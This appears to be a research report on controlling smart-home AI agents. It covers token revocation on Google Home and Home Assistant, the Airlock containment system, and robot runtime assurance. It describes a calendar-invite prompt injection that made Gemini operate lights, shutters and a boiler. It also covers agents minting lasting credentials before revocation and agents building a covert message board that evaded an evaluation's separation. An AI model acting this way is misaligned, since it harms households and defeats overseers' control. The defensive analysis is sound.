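The Home Assistant figures come from Home Assistant's *Authentication API* and its user guide, *Authentication*. Google says only that access tokens have "limited lifetimes", so the evidence for the one-hour figure is weaker. A sample response on the website *Google Identity* shows 3,599 seconds, and in *How to refrsh the access token provided by google*, a developer, kamalsingh200238, describes losing access to users' calendars after an hour. The six-month figure comes from a list of Google's rules quoted in a forum thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain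 period*, and Google may have changed the limit since.

Neither of the "without use" limits affects an agent that checks the house every day, because they remove only connections that the household has stopped using.

Home Assistant's long-lived tokens are meant for scripts and other programs that can't easily sign in. According to CodeWords, a software vendor, a token carries all the rights of the account that created it, and the owner can't limit it to particular devices. Tokens last ten years, so if someone pastes one into an agent's settings for a short experiment in 2026 and forgets it, it will keep working until 2036.

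### What the owner has to click

Mynavi News reports that owners can withdraw an agent's access to Google Home at any time, either in the Google Home app or on their Google Account page. The two methods may not have the same effect. For third-party apps in general, Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* says that removing an app on the account page ends only that person's link. If two partners have connected the same app and one removes it this way, the app can still reach the house through the other's link.

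The Home app is the safer choice for that reason. The owner taps their profile picture, then "Home settings", "Linked apps", the app's name and "Unlink home & remove access". The same screens let a manager remove one household member's link, or the link from a single lost phone.

On Home Assistant, the owner opens their user profile, goes to the Security tab and deletes the agent's refresh token. Home Assistant creates a token each time somebody signs in from a device, so the list may also include tokens for several phones and browsers. Software can revoke a token too, but Home Assistant returns the same success code whether or not the request worked. Asking the agent to read the state of a lamp afterwards is a useful check, because the request should fail if the agent's access is gone.

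Deleting Home Assistant's Model Context Protocol integration closes that connection to every agent at once. The agents' tokens may still be valid, though, because Home Assistant also accepts them on its ordinary programming interface. An agent that can send requests there directly might still control the house, so the owner should delete the tokens too.

Changing the password after a suspected break-in often leaves the agent connected. When Google began revoking tokens after a password change, it applied the rule only to apps with access to mail, according to its *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016). An agent with access only to home devices would keep its token. Home Assistant asks after a password change whether to sign out all other sessions, and they stay signed in if the owner answers "No".

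### Why a revoked token may still work

Revocation takes effect at the agent's next request only if the server checks each token against a current record. Some tokens instead carry a signed description of what the agent may do, and a server that checks only the signature will still accept a revoked token. *Revoking Access*, a guide to OAuth, says the only option in that case is to stop issuing new access tokens and wait for the existing ones to expire, and gives this as the main reason to keep such tokens short-lived. A company can also send its servers a list of revoked tokens, but must then keep that list up to date on every server.

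In Home Assistant, deleting a refresh token immediately revokes every access token it has granted, so the owner doesn't have to wait for the access tokens' half-hour lifetime to end. Immediate revocation is easier for software on one computer in the house than for a company that has to update servers around the world.

How quickly Google's servers stop accepting a revoked credential depends on the type of credential. *Revoke OAuth 2.0 access tokens by end user ID*, a Google Cloud guide to a product that companies use to manage their own APIs, warns that a revoked token may keep working for up to 180 seconds because servers temporarily store the result of an earlier check.

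API keys, which identify a project to Google's services, can take much longer to stop working. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until they stopped succeeding. Over ten trials, the last successful request came between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. During that time, Google's console displayed a message that the key could no longer make requests. Google first closed Leon's report without a fix, then reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

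Leon also found that service account keys, which programs use to sign in as themselves, stopped working in about 5 seconds, and that a newer kind of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working in about a minute. Google can therefore revoke some credentials quickly, but none of these tests covered the OAuth tokens that Home MCP uses.

One failed request doesn't prove that access has ended, because some servers register a key's deletion later than others. An owner's test might reach an updated server while the agent's next request reaches one that still accepts the key. A minute after deletion, 5% of requests still succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 79% in another. Leon advises treating the deletion of a leaked key as a 30-minute job and watching for unexpected use during that time.

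### One afternoon, step by step

Suppose that at 14:00 a planted instruction makes an agent start sending commands to the heating, lights and blinds in an empty house. The owner notices after five minutes if they get an alert on their phone, or at 17:30 when they come home if they don't. They take ten minutes to find the right screen for withdrawing access, because they try the agent's own app first, and another minute to confirm. The agent has just obtained a new one-hour access token, and the table compares servers that accept it until it expires with servers that check every request against a current record.

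| Step | No alert, token runs its full hour | Alert, token runs its full hour | Alert, token checked at every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 210 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Finds the right screen | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Confirms | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Last token stops working | 60 min | 60 min | 0 min |
| Exposure time | 281 min | 76 min | 16 min |

Without an alert, noticing the harm takes up three-quarters of the exposure time. If the harm began at bedtime, noticing it would take up even more, and the token's lifetime would hardly matter. Once an alert has cut that step to five minutes, the token's lifetime accounts for 79% of the remaining exposure time. When servers check every request, finding the right screen becomes the longest step, and the owner can shorten it by going through the menus once in advance.

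Under the earlier rate limit of ten commands at once plus five a minute, the three cases allow 1,415, 390 and 90 commands.

The hour is a worst case. If Google's servers took three minutes to stop accepting a Home MCP token, an owner with an alert would have an exposure time of 19 minutes.

### What remains after revocation

The owner has to go through the home's event history and restore the settings of each thermostat, blind and plug that the agent changed. Other changes are harder to see because they take effect later.

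Automations are the main example. If an agent on Home Assistant has created a rule that opens the garage at three every morning, the rule keeps running after the agent's access is withdrawn, until the owner finds and deletes it. With Google, by contrast, a third-party app's automations "will no longer run as expected" after someone removes the app's access, though that wording doesn't make clear whether they stop completely. The owner can check in the Home app, where the Automations tab lists them with the name of the app that created them. Removing access may also stop a useful automation, such as one that turns the heating on when frost is coming.

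An agent may also have made itself a new credential. On Home Assistant, any signed-in program can request a long-lived token for its own account. According to Home Assistant's developer guide, also called *Authentication*, each of these tokens has its own refresh token, so deleting the agent's original refresh token would probably leave the new one working for up to ten years. The owner also needs to check the list of long-lived tokens. The agent would have to create the token before its access was cut off, but it might not need long. Leon cites an earlier finding that deleted Amazon cloud keys kept working for about four seconds, which was enough to create new credentials. An entry code that the agent has added to a smart lock also keeps working after the agent's own access is withdrawn.

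Revoking an agent's access can't recall footage it has already copied, and may not stop a copy in progress. Home Assistant lets software create a signed link to a file, valid for 30 seconds by default, but checks the link only when the download starts, so a large video keeps downloading after the link expires. Deleting the refresh token invalidates only links that nobody has used yet.

The agent may also have another way to control the devices. A volunteer's server for Nest devices uses its own credentials, so it would stay connected after the owner disconnected Home MCP. If the owner has given the agent the password for the lock maker's app, the agent can sign in there, and an agent that operates the owner's browser can use any smart-home page already open.

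### When one company's cloud passes access to another

An agent's command to a smart lock may pass through several companies' systems. For example, the agent sends it to Google, Google sends it to the lock maker's cloud, and that cloud sends it to the lock. Each step depends on a separately granted permission. Disconnecting the agent from Google ends only the agent's link. The owner normally wants this, because the family still uses Google's link to the lock maker.

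One company may also treat an account link as active after the other has ended it. Google asks device makers to provide an address it can contact when a user unlinks an account, so that the maker can cancel the token it issued to Google. It also asks makers to report revocations on their side. If a maker hasn't set up that address, Google can't notify it this way, and the token may remain valid after the owner thinks the link is gone.

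Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Shattered Chain of Trust*, a USENIX Security paper, studied how clouds such as those of Philips Hue, LIFX, SmartThings, IFTTT and Google Home pass access to one another. Each company had built its own method, with no common standard. They found flaws with a partly automated checking tool and confirmed them by attacking real services. Through these flaws, a former employee or an Airbnb guest could gain unauthorized access to devices such as smart locks, or impersonate one device to trigger another. The companies they notified acknowledged the problems.

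In a follow-up, *Who's In Control?*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2021) bought and analysed 14 popular devices that accept commands through more than one system, such as the maker's own app and Apple's Home app. The systems generally didn't coordinate their access rules, so someone the owner had restricted in one could get around the restriction through another. The affected devices included locks and garage doors.

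The companies may have fixed these flaws since, and neither study involved AI agents. But the flaws came from a lack of coordination between systems, and connecting an agent adds another system to coordinate. After disconnecting an agent from the hub, an owner should check the app of each lock, camera and garage door to see which services and people still have access.

### Access that expires

A permission with an end date stops even if nobody decides to revoke it, but OAuth lets each company choose whether to set one. The 2025 version of the IETF draft *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* notes that OAuth has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire.

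Google's seven-day limit happens to give a household project's connection an end date, but only while the project's status is "Testing". Google's *Authorization Errors*, a troubleshooting guide for Nest developers, treats the weekly expiry as a problem to solve by getting the project approved and into production. The Home MCP set-up that Constantin describes ends with publishing the app, so an owner who completes it probably has a connection with no fixed end date.

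A weekly expiry would limit a forgotten connection to seven days. It would do much less to stop misuse that the owner hasn't noticed, because an owner who still finds the agent useful would sign in again. People could also get used to approving the weekly sign-in without reading it. And the connection may expire at a bad time, such as when the owner is on holiday and the agent is managing the heating in freezing weather.

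Access that is needed only for a limited time can be set to expire. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues, 2025) describes CollabIoT, a system for visitors' devices, such as a delivery robot that needs to open a garage once. When a device arrives, the system gives it a signed token that lists what it may do, and the owner can limit access to the duration of the visit. A small program in front of each household device checks the token and enforces any rate limit. Setting up a visitor took about 150 milliseconds, and each check added at most 0.3 milliseconds. A program that checked only the signature and expiry time would accept a revoked token until it expired, so expiry also limits how long access can continue if revocation is late.

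An agent's access could also be set to expire. An owner going on holiday could let it control the lights and blinds for 14 days. For a single request, such as "check whether I locked up", the permission could end after five minutes. Home Assistant's example of a program requesting a long-lived token includes a "lifespan" of 365, presumably in days, so a program may be able to request a token that lasts much less than ten years.

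### One device or the whole house

An owner may hesitate to withdraw an agent's access if the only option is to withdraw all of it. If the agent has started doing odd things with the garage door but also runs the heating for an elderly parent, disconnecting it would also stop it from running the heating. With a separate permission for each device, the owner could revoke the agent's access to the garage door in a minute and investigate the rest later.

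Google lets a manager switch a third-party app's access on or off for each type of device and, for sensitive types such as locks, for each individual device. Home MCP may not offer the same switches, since reports of its launch describe access to every device.

If a family allows an app to use all their locks, the app also gets access to any lock they add later. If they exclude even one existing lock, the app can't use a new lock until the family approves it. For device types that Google doesn't treat as sensitive, new devices link automatically as long as the type is switched on.

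Google also limits which types of device an app may request. Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* explains that a holiday-rental app has a reason to request access to locks, while a film-streaming app doesn't. This limit does little to restrict a general-purpose agent, which could give a plausible reason for requesting almost any type of device.

In Home Assistant, removing a device from the list of exposed entities takes it away from an agent limited to Device control, but also from the household's voice assistant.

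Shastri and colleagues found that Nest, Alexa and SmartThings gave human guests either full access or none. The camera maker Wyze let users share individual devices, and Apple's system offered a few levels of access, such as viewing without control. In CollabIoT, an owner describes a rule in ordinary words, such as letting a babysitter use the baby-room camera and lights, and a language model translates it into a form the system can enforce. Further steps check the result, and the researchers report that every rule in their tests was correct. Those checks matter because an earlier study they cite found that language models writing access rules for Amazon's cloud tended to allow too much.

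### Who can revoke

In Google Home, managers can remove an app's access, including access that another manager set up. Google also has a "Member" role with limited access, which children can also have, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Home app ‘Member’ role with limited access, support for children*. If a family's only manager is on a ten-hour flight when an agent starts misbehaving, the people at home may notice within minutes and still have no way to disconnect it in the app. Making a second adult a manager solves this, but that person can then connect agents too.

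In Home Assistant, the Security tab affects only the user's own account, so one person can't use it to delete another's token. The person who first set up the system is its "owner" and can manage other users. Another reason to give an agent its own account is that deleting the account also deletes its refresh tokens, so the owner doesn't have to work out which entry in a long list belongs to the agent.

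Guests, tenants and carers usually have no account, so they may not know that an agent is connected and cannot check. They can still turn the thermostat dial, unplug the heater or use a key. Unplugging the router cuts off an agent that runs in the cloud, but it also disconnects cameras and the owner's remote access. An agent on a computer in the house can keep working through the local network until someone turns off the hub or that computer. Few homes have a single control that anyone nearby can recognise and use, like the emergency stop on a factory machine.

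A person living with a controlling partner may need to end an agent's access more than other users do, yet be less able to do it. The partner may be the only manager, and if the person turns off the router, the partner can reconnect the agent once it is back on. Unplugging a camera stops it from recording, but the partner may notice within minutes that it is offline.

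## What have tests on real and simulated devices shown?

In tests with real lamps, software outside the model stopped every command it tried to stop. Such software matters because other tests show that planted text and wrong data can make a model send commands its user never wanted. None of these studies measures how much a rate limit, a blocklist or revocation contributes by itself.

### Lights, shutters and a boiler

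Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a test in a Tel Aviv flat. Three security researchers planted instructions in a calendar invitation, then asked Google's assistant, Gemini, to summarise the week's events. Gemini followed the planted instructions and turned off the lights, opened the shutters on four windows at once and turned on the boiler, none of which the residents had requested.

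*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, including three that involved household devices. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and filmed every attack. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old, so the results don't show how often a current model would follow the same text.

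Gemini's home controls launched with the blocklist described earlier, which covered some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. Willison's *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, a post from when Google was adding the controls, quotes help text that also lists garage doors. The list didn't cover lights, heating or window coverings, the kinds of device that the attack operated in the flat. If the list still applied during the researchers' tests, the attack didn't have to bypass it. A copy of Google's help page from April 2026 still gives unlocking a door as its example of what Gemini can't do.

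A rate limit would not have stopped the attack either. Even if the platform had counted each shutter separately, the whole attack needed only about six commands, and the ten-token bucket in the earlier example would have let them all through.

Nassi and colleagues rated the harm on a five-step scale. For safety, they rated turning off the lights or starting the boiler "moderate". They rated opening a window "severe", because a burglar could climb in. However, Wired describes shutters rolling up, not windows opening. A burglar would still have to get through the glass, so "severe" may overstate what happened in the flat.

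Google asked for 90 days to fix the problems. In June 2025, it reported that it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, software to detect planted instructions, and stricter handling of web links. It called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video. Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and calculated that defences could lower the ratings to between very low and medium. Those ratings combine estimates of impact and likelihood, so they don't measure how many attacks would still succeed. The extra confirmations also depend on people reading them, and most people in the studies described earlier approved too much.

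Andy Wen, a Google security manager, told Wired that no malicious hackers had used these flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". He also objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks had worked through an email's subject or a document's title instead. Wen spoke in 2025, before Google gave outside agents access to homes, so his assurance doesn't cover them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes Wired's article, but the article describes a staged demonstration, so its listing isn't evidence that a household was harmed.

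### How Airlock contains a mistake

Disconnecting one agent may not be enough if several agents work together. If a planning agent misreads a family's calendar and passes its plan to the agents that run the heating and the lights, those agents will still act on the wrong plan after somebody disconnects the planner.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, built a system for this situation and tested it on real lamps. The agents never hold device credentials. A control program on each computer receives every command and every message between agents, and checks whether the sender has permission. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions it already has. The program can also stop a task that exceeds its time or resource quota.

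The control programs log which agent read which piece of information. When an agent wants to switch a lamp, a gateway checks its permission again and writes the command in the log before passing it to Home Assistant. If an alert identifies a piece of information as wrong, Airlock uses the log to find every agent that has read it or anything based on it. The paper calls these agents "tainted".

Airlock can then respond in two ways. "Full quarantine" pauses every tainted agent and holds its commands. The "optimized cut" looks for the set of restrictions that separates the tainted agents from the lamps while interrupting as little useful work as possible. For example, it might withdraw an assistant's permission to use the lamps but let the assistant keep answering questions.

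The second method must account for delays, because a restriction that arrives after the lamp has switched is useless. Airlock allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for a restriction to reach its destination, so it counts a restriction as effective only against commands due more than 450 milliseconds later. If time is short, it first blocks everything the wrong information might reach, then lifts the unnecessary blocks only after every computer involved has confirmed the restrictions and sent an up-to-date log.

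### What happened to the lamps

The main test used three meeting rooms and a lobby. A planning agent read a shared calendar, and other agents used its plan to set the lamps and post announcements in the meeting rooms. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule. A simple program ran the lobby lamps on a fixed timetable without reading the calendar.

Zhan and colleagues ran this test 161 times with six arrangements of language models. More than half of the runs used Qwen 3.8 27B on the researchers' own computers. The others used Gemma 4, GPT 6.1 Sol, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5, or a mixture of Opus and Qwen. In most runs, the researchers showed either the planner or a single room's agent one altered calendar booking. In all of these runs, the agent that read the false booking treated it as true.

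The researchers triggered the alert themselves, 20 seconds after the agent read the calendar. In runs without Airlock, the agents then sent 96 wrong lamp commands and posted 39 wrong announcements. With either of Airlock's methods, no wrong command or announcement got through after the alert.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the gateway's log with Home Assistant's own record of the lamps. All 1,870 lamp changes matched a command that the gateway had logged, and none of the 704 commands it held reached a lamp. They made this check after the experiment because the one they had planned was inconclusive. If the 704 commands were independent, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. Commands from the same run probably aren't independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

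This is good evidence that a check outside the model can work regardless of what the model believes. It's weaker evidence that the check would stop an agent that tries to get around it, because Zhan and colleagues excluded agents that deliberately attack the controls, and none of their agents had another way to reach the lamps. A household agent could have another way if it also knew the password for the lamp maker's app.

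The test also leaves out the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, which is the slowest part of revocation. Airlock's selective method contained the fault a median of 0.16 to 0.55 seconds after the alert, depending on the model and where the false booking entered. In the earlier example of a planted instruction, an owner without an alert took three and a half hours to notice. Wrong commands sent before the alert also reached the lamps. When the false booking affected only one room, that room's agent sent an average of 1.8 lamp commands per run before Airlock stopped it.

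### What containment cost

A separate test measured how much legitimate work is lost under different responses to an alert. An assistant answered questions and operated a desk lamp, using a schedule that contained an error. Another agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule, so there was no reason to stop it. Zhan and colleagues triggered the alert either early, before the assistant had read the schedule, or 15 seconds after the assistant began work. They ran each response five times at each alert time. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average per run, first for the early alert and then for the late one.

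| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Other agent's legitimate commands | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 13 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 13 / 10 | 45 / 0 |
| Cut off the faulty agent's later messages | 17 / 11 | 13 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
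| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 | 9 / 0 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 | 9 / 0 |

The nearest thing in these studies to a test of a blocklist was a block on all device commands. This block began only after the alert, whereas a blocklist applies all the time and usually names a few dangerous actions. It stopped every wrong lamp command, but it also stopped everything the agent that was not at fault was trying to do. In a household, blocking all commands after a problem with the lights would also stop the agent that runs the heating.

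Blocking the faulty schedule is closer to revocation, and its effect depended on timing. When the block came before the assistant had read the schedule, all 45 answers were right and no wrong command reached the lamp. When it came afterwards, as many wrong commands got through as with no response at all. Typically, seven had already run before the late alert, and Airlock could not undo them.

The table doesn't show the wrong answers that the assistant gave under the optimized cut, about 33 to 36 per run. The cut treated only device commands as dangerous, so the assistant could still talk. Full quarantine silenced the assistant, so it gave no wrong answers. A wrong answer about when the heating will come on is usually a nuisance, but one about whether the door is locked could matter if somebody relies on it.

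The researchers also compared the responses in seven simulated office-style workflows, in which scripted programs replaced language models. Across 54 runs, blocking every protected action prevented all harm after the alert but kept a median of 65% of the healthy work that was at risk. Full quarantine kept 83%, and the optimized cut kept 100%. Cutting off only the faulty agent's later messages worked in 12 of the 54 runs. When mistakes spread very quickly, full quarantine kept 54% and the optimized cut still kept 100%.

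The simpler quarantine is probably enough for an ordinary home. In matched runs, the optimized cut kept an average of only 4.3 percentage points more work than quarantine, and that difference could have been chance. Quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages.

One alternative is to return a workflow to a point before the mistake and run it again, which LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, can do. This eventually completed nearly all the healthy work, but it repeated 25 actions outside the computer. Such repeats are a problem for physical devices because a pet feeder, for example, could dispense the same meal twice.

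Airlock also failed to scale to 63 agents in a stress test. Its central log fell so far behind that Airlock never confirmed containment in 22 attempts, and wrong actions got through after the alert in 21 of them. Few households will run 63 agents, but a company managing many homes from one server might.

Zhan and colleagues also cite a real case of stopping agents too late, though it didn't involve household devices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used shared credentials to build a message board during a security evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the board, but this did not remove the access that had made the board possible, and within two days newly started agents had built another.

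### How often agents choose the wrong command

The researchers introduced the errors in the Airlock tests. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) instead measured how well models choose commands when the information is correct. The study used HomeBench, a set of 175,000 simulated household requests, some of which the home can't carry out. It tested each model on 250 examples from HomeBench's hardest category, in which one request mixes possible and impossible instructions for several devices.

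Their F1 score compares the commands a model sends with the correct ones. It falls when the model leaves out a command or adds a wrong one. If a request needs three commands and the model sends two of them plus a wrong one, it scores 67%.

The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate 50 harder scenarios about problems at home, such as power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life. They checked each one by hand and reported scores on 25. The table gives scores for the models answering in one attempt and for the same models using ReAct, a method in which the model acts, observes the result and then chooses its next action.

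| Model | Hardest HomeBench requests, one attempt | Same requests, in steps | Failure scenarios, one attempt | Same scenarios, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.7% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2% | 85.3% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 47.0% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0% | 77.7% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4% | 45.4% | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3% | 27.7% | 41.2% | 37.6% |

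Grok got the best result on HomeBench, 89.9%, after the researchers used examples to improve its instructions. No model reached 50% on the failure scenarios with any method. Most of these models are a year or more old, and newer ones may do better. The scores also don't measure harm, since switching off the wrong lamp lowers a score as much as unlocking the wrong door.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's figures give little support for their conclusion that agents working in steps did better on the failure scenarios, or for their recommendation to use such agents for that purpose. Averaged across the six models, the scores were 43.4% for one attempt and 43.5% for ReAct. Reflexion, a more elaborate method in which the agent also reviews its own mistakes, averaged 42.3%. With only 25 scenarios, the margin of error for each model was between 5 and 10 points.

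The researchers also connected their agents to a working Home Assistant system. The agents could use only the tools the researchers had written for them, which reached Home Assistant's ordinary programming interface but not the part that manages the operating system and network. Access depended on a temporary token that the owner could revoke early. When the researchers asked the agents to reach the forbidden part, the agents failed, though they kept trying to get the same information with the tools they had. The allowlist worked in this small test, but the researchers don't report how many times they tried it.

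Within those tools, the agents had a lot of freedom. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected Home Assistant's narrower connection for language models because it excluded administrative tasks, and their agents wrote working automations. An automation can keep running after the token that created it stops working. The experiment was safe mostly because of the choice of devices, which were simulated apart from a few real ones such as a smart light. The researchers sensibly left out anything critical, so the test can't show whether the other precautions would have protected a lock or an oven. They also never removed the precautions to measure their effect.

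### A simulated home with a door to unlock

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) includes a smart home among its 16 simulated environments. The agent there has six tools, which let it list devices, check their state, change their state, set schedules, view a camera and unlock a door. Nothing outside the model limits the use of these tools, so the study measures only whether the model itself refuses.

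Twenty-five of the study's 400 harmful requests involve the smart home. They include using access kept after a break-up to harass a former partner, pressuring a tenant through the home's controls, and disabling carbon monoxide detectors. The requests come from the person instructing the agent, so they test misuse rather than prompt injection. A blocklist could include the carbon monoxide detectors. The harassment case is a revocation problem, because somebody should have withdrawn the harasser's access after the break-up.

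Sun and colleagues presented each harmful request after the agent had completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks, such as turning on the living-room lights. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent had behaved safely. The main results combine all 16 environments, with no separate figure for the home. Seven openly available models behaved safely between 6% and 83% of the time when the harmful request came first, and between 58% and 92% of the time after 20 ordinary tasks. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt helped, but the models were still less safe at the start of a conversation.

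If the same pattern holds at home, an agent that opens a new conversation for each request would always be at its least careful, as would one that checks the house every 15 minutes with no memory of the last check. Sun and colleagues recommend having the agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it meets a risky request. This is easy to do, but even the safest model in the study still failed about one time in twelve after 20 tasks, which is far too often for an agent that controls a front-door lock.

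### What a test of the three controls would have to vary

None of these four studies isolates the effect of a rate limit, a blocklist or revocation. Ji and colleagues came closer for blocked actions by comparing simulated attacks with and without their access rules, but those rules also depend on where a request came from. Du and colleagues tested call thresholds only as part of a larger system. Airlock's tests varied how early the alert came but not the number of commands allowed.

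A rate limit would probably have done little in the desk-lamp test. Without containment, there were still 20 wrong lamp commands despite an early alert. The assistant received 45 questions, one every two seconds, which would take about 90 seconds. In that time, a limit that allows a burst of ten commands plus five more per minute would accept at most 17 of the 20. A correct schedule would presumably have produced about as many commands, so the limit would have refused some of those too. A rate limit can only separate harmful commands from useful ones when the harmful ones come faster.

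To measure the effect of each control, researchers would have to switch the three on and off separately, in all eight combinations. They would also have to test several rate limits, compare a short blocklist with an allowlist, and vary the exposure time before revocation from seconds to hours, since an alert after 20 seconds is optimistic for a home. They should test each combination against all four sources of harm: the agent's own errors, planted instructions, an agent that knowingly exceeds its task, and a person who misuses the agent. The attacker should know the limits and be able to pace commands to stay under them.

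Researchers should measure harm in the house instead of counting commands. For a lock, that might be the number of minutes the door was open to a stranger, and for a heater, how much too hot the room got and for how long. They would also have to count the ordinary requests that each control blocked, because otherwise the strictest setting would always score best.

Eight combinations and four sources of harm make 32 conditions, without varying the settings. If researchers spread Airlock's 161 runs across them, each condition would get about five. A control that allowed no harm in five runs could still fail up to 45% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 5% of the time takes about 60 runs without a failure, or 1,920 runs across all conditions. That is practical for lamps, which respond in under a second. If each heating run lasted an eight-hour night, the tests would take 640 days in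 one room, even back to back, so researchers would have to simulate the temperature and check the simulation against a few real rooms.

Researchers can't easily measure in a laboratory how long a family takes to notice an agent's unwanted actions. They could instead let an agent make harmless but unwanted changes in volunteers' homes, such as turning on a lamp at the wrong time, and record when somebody disconnects the agent. The volunteers would have to agree in advance, so they would probably notice sooner than people who don't know that something may go wrong.

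## Do the same limits work for robots, vehicles and industrial plant?

Factories limited what machines could do long before language models controlled any of them. Factory limits act on a machine's motion or physical condition, while a smart-home platform's limits act on commands. The difference hardly matters for a lamp, but it matters for a robot arm, which can hurt somebody while carrying out a single command.

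### The older versions of the three controls

The nearest equivalent of a rate limit is a speed limit. A robot arm whose controller caps it at 250 millimetres a second won't exceed that speed, however many commands it receives. Ramp limits, like the one suggested earlier for thermostats, cap acceleration so that the arm doesn't lurch. If the arm touches someone, a force limit caps how hard it can press.

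Like a blocklist, an interlock can rule out an action completely, but it checks a physical condition instead of the action's name. A microwave oven won't start with its door open, whichever button someone presses, and a robot in a fenced cell loses power when a worker opens the gate. A new command added by a software update can't get around an interlock, whereas Matter's "unbolt" command could get around a blocklist that named only "unlock". But each condition needs its own switch or sensor, and workers sometimes tape down a switch that slows them down.

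Revoking an agent's access leaves the machine doing whatever it was last told to do, so a robot under an agent's control also needs an emergency stop. Anyone within reach can press the button without an account or password, and the machine stays stopped until a person resets it. The emergency stop leaves the agent's permission in place, so unless someone also revokes it, the agent could repeat the same motion after the reset.

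### Why counting commands says little about a robot

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steer simulated robot arms directly. In each call, the model named a target position for a gripper. Ordinary software planned the path and played it back at 25 steps a second, so one call could start a motion lasting several seconds.

Suppose an arm carries a mug one metre across a kitchen table at 0.25 metres a second. The trip takes 4 seconds and 100 steps, but the agent sends only one command. Any rate limit that lets the arm work at all would allow that command, even if a child's hand is 30 centimetres along the path.

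Counting steps instead would favour the more dangerous motion. At 0.5 metres a second, the same trip takes 2 seconds and 50 steps, so the faster motion uses half as much of the allowance. If the moving parts and the mug weigh 5 kilograms, their kinetic energy quadruples, from about 0.16 to 0.63 joules. A limit of five steps a minute would let the slower arm move only 5 centimetres a minute, too slow to be useful.

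Zhang and colleagues' simulator did have a budget that fell in proportion to the distance moved, like a token bucket that removes tokens for each centimetre. This limits the total movement in an attempt, but it can't protect a hand 10 centimetres away.

Multiplying an arm's speed by the exposure time, which is now a matter of seconds, gives the distance it travels before someone stops it. If a bystander takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second travels about 38 centimetres. At 1 metre a second it travels 1.5 metres, which is farther than many arms can reach. A speed limit therefore gives people time to react, but keeping a slow arm away from the child's hand also requires a check on where the arm is going.

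### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a simple controller stands by to take over from a complicated one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that does the work, a backup that keeps the system safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. The primary controller can be a person, a language model or anything else. Engineers keep the backup and monitor simple enough to verify by proof and testing.

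*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule for one common design, called Simplex:

```
command sent = primary's command,  if the predicted next state is in the safe set
               backup's command,   otherwise
```

The safe set contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a household robot is 2.05 metres from the edge of a staircase and rolling towards it at 1 metre a second. Its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second.

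1. The primary controller proposes to continue at 1 metre a second.
2. The monitor predicts that the robot will be 1.95 metres from the edge a tenth of a second later.
3. Braking from there would take half a metre, so the robot could still stop in time. The monitor passes the command.
4. The monitor passes 14 more commands in the same way, until the robot is 0.55 metres from the edge. The next one would take it to 0.45 metres, which is too close to stop.
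5. The monitor discards that command and the backup brakes. The robot stops 5 centimetres from the edge.

A rule that only prohibited going over the edge would fail, because it would accept every command until the robot was 5 centimetres away, when the robot would need another 45 centimetres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't broken a rule against hitting the wall, but it is no longer in a safe state.

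The monitor does not depend on how the primary controller chose a command, so engineers can replace the language model without verifying the backup again. This is a large advantage when companies release new models every few months.

The guarantee depends on accurate information about the robot and the room. If a wet floor halves the braking, the same robot would end up nearly half a metre past the edge. Engineers can assume the worst floor, but then the monitor brakes about a metre from the stairs even on a dry floor, so the robot can't work near them.

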